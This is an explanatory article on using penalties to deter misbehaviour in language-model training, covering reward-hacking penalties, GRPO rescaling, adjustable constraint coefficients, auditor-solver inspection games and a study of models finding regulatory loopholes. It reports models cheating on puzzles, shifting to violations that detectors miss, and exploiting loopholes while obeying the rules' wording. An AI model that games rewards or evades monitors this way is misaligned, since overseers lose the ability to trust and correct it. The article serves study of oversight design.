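Calling the sanction a "fee" instead of a "punishment" lowered contributions for three of the four model sizes that Teo tested, consistent with the fine-as-price effect, but raised them for the fourth. The neutral word "points" did the same, so the drop may have had nothing to do with "fee" sounding like a price. The software recorded a zero for any punishment decision it couldn't read, so the models may have punished more than the data show. The models all came from one family, and the largest had only 32 billion parameters, so more capable models might learn from punishment where these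 did not.

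## What happens when penalties are built into training

Describing a fine in a prompt leaves the model itself unchanged. A penalty in training changes the model's parameters. The developer scores each response as

score = reward − c × detected violations,

where c is the penalty coefficient. Suppose a violation adds 10 to the reward and a detector catches it 20% of the time. The penalty then costs 0.2 × c on average, so the violation stops paying only if c exceeds 50. This is Becker's condition, with the coefficient as the fine.

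An average detection rate of 20% can hide a version of the violation that the detector always misses. For example, a model might use two versions equally often, with the detector catching one 40% of the time and the other never. A penalty coefficient of 60 then reduces the reward for the first version by 24 on average and leaves the reward for the second unchanged. Training makes the first version rarer and keeps reinforcing the second, as it would with a coefficient of 600. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that light penalties did not stop a small model from cheating, and that detectors with random errors worked at least as well as equally accurate ones whose errors followed a pattern.

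A penalty also can't train a model to avoid violations that it never tries during training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train eight small models on arithmetic puzzles, which the models could either solve or pass by cheating, with no penalty for cheating. Only two learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with the models that hadn't, but first trained them to imitate about 15,600 sample solutions, 1.2% of which cheated. This time one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in 96% of its final tests. A developer who saw that this model hadn't learned to cheat in the first experiment could easily have concluded that it needed no penalty.

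### When a larger coefficient makes no difference

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the scores of several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

The division can cancel the effect of a large penalty. If one response in a group of eight violates the rule and the other seven score 0, an undetected violation scores 10, which becomes +2.65 after rescaling. A detected violation scores −50 when c is 60, which becomes −2.65, and it would still become −2.65 if c were 6,000. Since the detector misses four violations in five, training encourages the violation on average, however large c is. Training would discourage it on average only if the detector caught more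 than half of the violations. The size of c matters more when several responses in a group violate the rule or when the lawful ones differ in quality, but violations are usually rare when a model first starts producing them.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show more generally that this rescaling gives a penalty a different weight from the one the developer chose. They instead rescale the reward and the violations separately before combining them. With this change, training in the example discourages the violation once the penalty's weight is more than five times the reward's. That threshold is again Becker's ratio of the gain to the detection probability.

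### Limiting violations instead of pricing them

A developer can also set a limit, such as detected violations in at most 1% of responses, and let the coefficient adjust. After each batch of responses, the training program changes it by

step size × (detected violation rate − limit),

but never lets it fall below zero. Suppose the model always violates, the detector catches 20% of violations, and the step size is 50. The coefficient starts at zero and rises by 50 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 9.5 per batch. After six batches it is 57, and violating no longer pays. Once detected violations fall below the limit, the coefficient starts to decline. If it drops below 50, violating pays again and the coefficient eventually rises. It therefore tends to hover around the value that Becker's condition requires, even though the developer knew neither the gain nor the detection probability. The weight followed this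 path in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), rising while a language model exceeded a limit on harmfulness and falling once it complied.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use limits for any non-negotiable requirement. One reason is that sometimes no fixed coefficient leads to the best permitted choice. In their example, training chooses a number x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible, while sin x must stay within a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the best permitted choice is x = π/6. But with a fixed penalty of c × sin x, any c below 1 leads to x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, and any c above 1 leads to x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Training with an adjustable coefficient can find π/6, although in this example it needs a method that damps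 the coefficient's swings.

Their other reasons are practical. Finding a good fixed coefficient often takes several full training runs. Developers are also easier to hold to a limit, because raising it from 1% to 3% visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a coefficient can look like routine tuning.

Girgis and colleagues compared the two approaches on a model that plans routes for a self-driving car. One requirement was to stay within the drivable area. The table shows results on real driving scenes. All three trained versions used separate rescaling.

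| Training | Scenes where the car stayed in the drivable area | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.84 |
| Fixed, equal weights | 66.1% | 0.95 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by the researchers | 76.5% | 0.89 |
| Adjustable weights, target of 99% | 92.8% | 0.80 |

With fixed penalty weights, the model learned to make faster progress by leaving the drivable area more often than before. Adjustable weights reversed this but still missed the target, and compliance was only 83% on harder simulated scenes.

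The approach has also worked for limiting the length of language models' answers. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an adjustable penalty to shorten a math model's answers by 52%, while its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%. An earlier method with a fixed penalty shortened them by 37% and reduced accuracy to 47.2%. The researchers also capped the penalty coefficient, because a short wrong answer would outscore a long correct one if the penalty were large enough.

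A limit on detected violations still allows undetected ones. If the detector catches 20% of violations, a 1% limit on detected violations allows a true rate of 5%. If the model switches to a version of the violation that the detector never catches, the detected rate falls to zero, and the penalty coefficient gradually falls to zero too. A fixed penalty would at least keep deterring the version that the detector can catch.

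### Training the auditor too

Agarwal and colleagues train the detector along with the model it checks. The two, called the auditor and the solver, play an inspection game. In its mixed equilibrium,

rate of good behavior = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp),

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M).

The auditor gains r_catch for catching misbehavior, loses r_audit for each check and loses r_fp for each false alarm. As in the deterrence margin, Ω is the solver's gain from misbehaving and r_A − r_M is what it loses if caught. If r_catch is 10, r_audit is 1 and r_fp is 0, the solver behaves well 90% of the time, as the company did in the earlier example. Raising r_fp to 2 lowers this to 9/12, or 75%, because checking is then worthwhile only if misbehavior is more common.

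Learning agents may never settle at this equilibrium, because nothing in the game reliably returns them to it after they drift away. Even if they did, the developer would prefer a solver that always behaves well and an auditor that rarely needs to check. That outcome isn't an equilibrium, but models change gradually during training, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training goes on to keep both models near it.

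The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a solver and an auditor, on programming problems. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards and trained the solver for 75 steps, then the auditor for 75. It then scored the results on separate problems, giving full credit for correct programs, some credit for errors that the auditor caught, a little for declining, and a heavy penalty for errors that the auditor missed. The controller was more likely to reuse sets of rewards that had recently led to good results.

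The researchers count a wrong program as a hallucination. The table gives wrong programs as a share of all responses to the validation problems, including those where the solver declined.

| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The reported 52% reduction is from 59.8%, the best result among the three alternatives, to 28.6%. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, the rate was 84.0% with fixed rewards of 0 or 1 and 56.8% with changing rewards, a 32% reduction. Under those fixed rewards, the solver earned 0 for a wrong program whether or not the auditor caught it, so the 32% figure doesn't compare changing rewards with a fixed penalty.

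The fixed default rewards did include a penalty. A correct program earned 1, declining earned 0.1, an undetected wrong program earned 0.1, and a detected one lost 1. Suppose the solver has a 20% chance of getting a problem right. If the auditor catches half of all wrong programs, attempting the problem earns 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.16 on average, so declining is better. If the auditor catches none, attempting it earns 0.28 on average, so guessing is better. In the experiment, the auditor gradually stopped checking as correct programs became more common. Partway through training, it declined to check 99.7% of the time, so the solver almost never incurred the penalty, even though it was still part of the reward.

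With changing rewards, the solver made fewer errors partly because it declined more often, and on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems than the solver with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. It chose sensibly when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer, it failed 99% of the LiveCodeBench problems it had declined, compared with 85% of all the problems. But a low error rate alone can be misleading. A solver trained alone with a small reward for declining made errors in only 1% of its responses because it declined 97.5% of the time.

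The researchers trained each main version only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. None of the three alternatives changed rewards at random, so it isn't clear how much the controller's choices added beyond the effect of varying the rewards.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a way to keep the auditor working. A separate judge would review every flagged answer and a secret random sample of the rest, and would penalize both the solver and the auditor for errors the auditor missed. If the judge is always right and reviews 5% of unflagged answers, the solver faces at least a 5% chance of detection even when the auditor flags nothing. Deterring a gain of 10 would then take a penalty above 200.

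### Searching for loopholes

Laws rarely define harm as completely as the programming tests define a wrong answer. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems to study how gaps in the rules affect training. They based 32 on real regulations as worded before the authorities closed known loopholes. They planted loopholes in 20 invented systems, then rewrote those systems in fictional worlds to make the other 20.

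Qwen3-30B, the model being trained, was given the rules and scoring criteria and wrote plans in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Flash, a second language model, simulated each plan's consequences and scored it, and training rewarded the highest-scoring plans. The prompts contained no instructions to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke that rule received no reward.

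Across 60 plans per regulation, the trained model found an average of 61% of the historical loopholes. The untrained model found 54% with the same number of plans, so most of this ability was there before training. In the fictional systems, the untrained model did better, with 61% compared with 52% for the trained model. The historical loopholes are also publicly documented, so the model may have memorized some of them.

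These percentages depend on Gemini, which both simulated the consequences of each plan and judged whether the plan matched a known loophole. Gemini's judgments matched human labels on 93 of 100 plans, although the two annotators had agreed with each other on only 83 before a third settled the rest. Annotators accepted 90% of its descriptions of what a plan involved. Neither check shows that the simulated consequences were realistic. A plan that matched a known loophole targeted the same weakness, but it might not work.

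A model can also score well by exploiting the simulator instead of the rules. To test for this, Liu and colleagues asked the model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and it was right only 54% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model wasn't exploiting the simulator, because training can reinforce behavior that exploits a quirk the model can't identify when asked. The researchers repeated the training with four other open-weight models, which found 46% to 52% of the historical loopholes, but did not test any closed frontier models.

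### Why larger penalties changed so little

Liu and colleagues then multiplied every penalty in the scoring criteria for the historical systems by weights ranging from 0 to 20. With heavier penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found about the same share of the known loopholes.

Suppose two plans each yield a gain of 10 and do the same harm. One breaks a named rule and has a 20% chance of a penalty of 10. The other doesn't trigger any listed penalty.

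| Penalty weight | Average score, plan that breaks a named rule | Average score, plan that triggers no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | 10 |

A heavier penalty makes the first plan unprofitable but leaves the second as profitable as before, just as a heavier fine for price-fixing agreements does not deter tacit collusion. The solver in the programming experiment had no equivalent of the second plan. A program either passed the tests or failed them, so when the auditor was working, the solver could avoid the penalty only by writing a correct program or declining. That is why changing the incentives could reduce errors in that experiment, while heavier penalties hardly affected the search for loopholes in the other.

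The flat result may understate what penalties can do. Training rewarded each plan mainly by its rank among the six plans in its group, so once a penalty put a plan in last place, a larger penalty had no further effect. The measure also counted a loophole as found if a single plan used it, so it could stay flat even if penalties made such plans rarer. Because the system banned each loophole after the model exploited it, the model had to keep finding new ones to score well, whereas a real company could keep using the first.

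Adding rules didn't stop the model from finding loopholes. In five of the historical systems, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100, and the model was still finding them at the end. Some later plans used the same underlying method but complied with the wording of the new rules. When asked to review its own plans, the model flagged an average of only 37% of the loopholes. If it missed loopholes at random, a penalty of just over 27 would deter a gain of 10. But it consistently missed certain kinds, which would remain profitable at any penalty.
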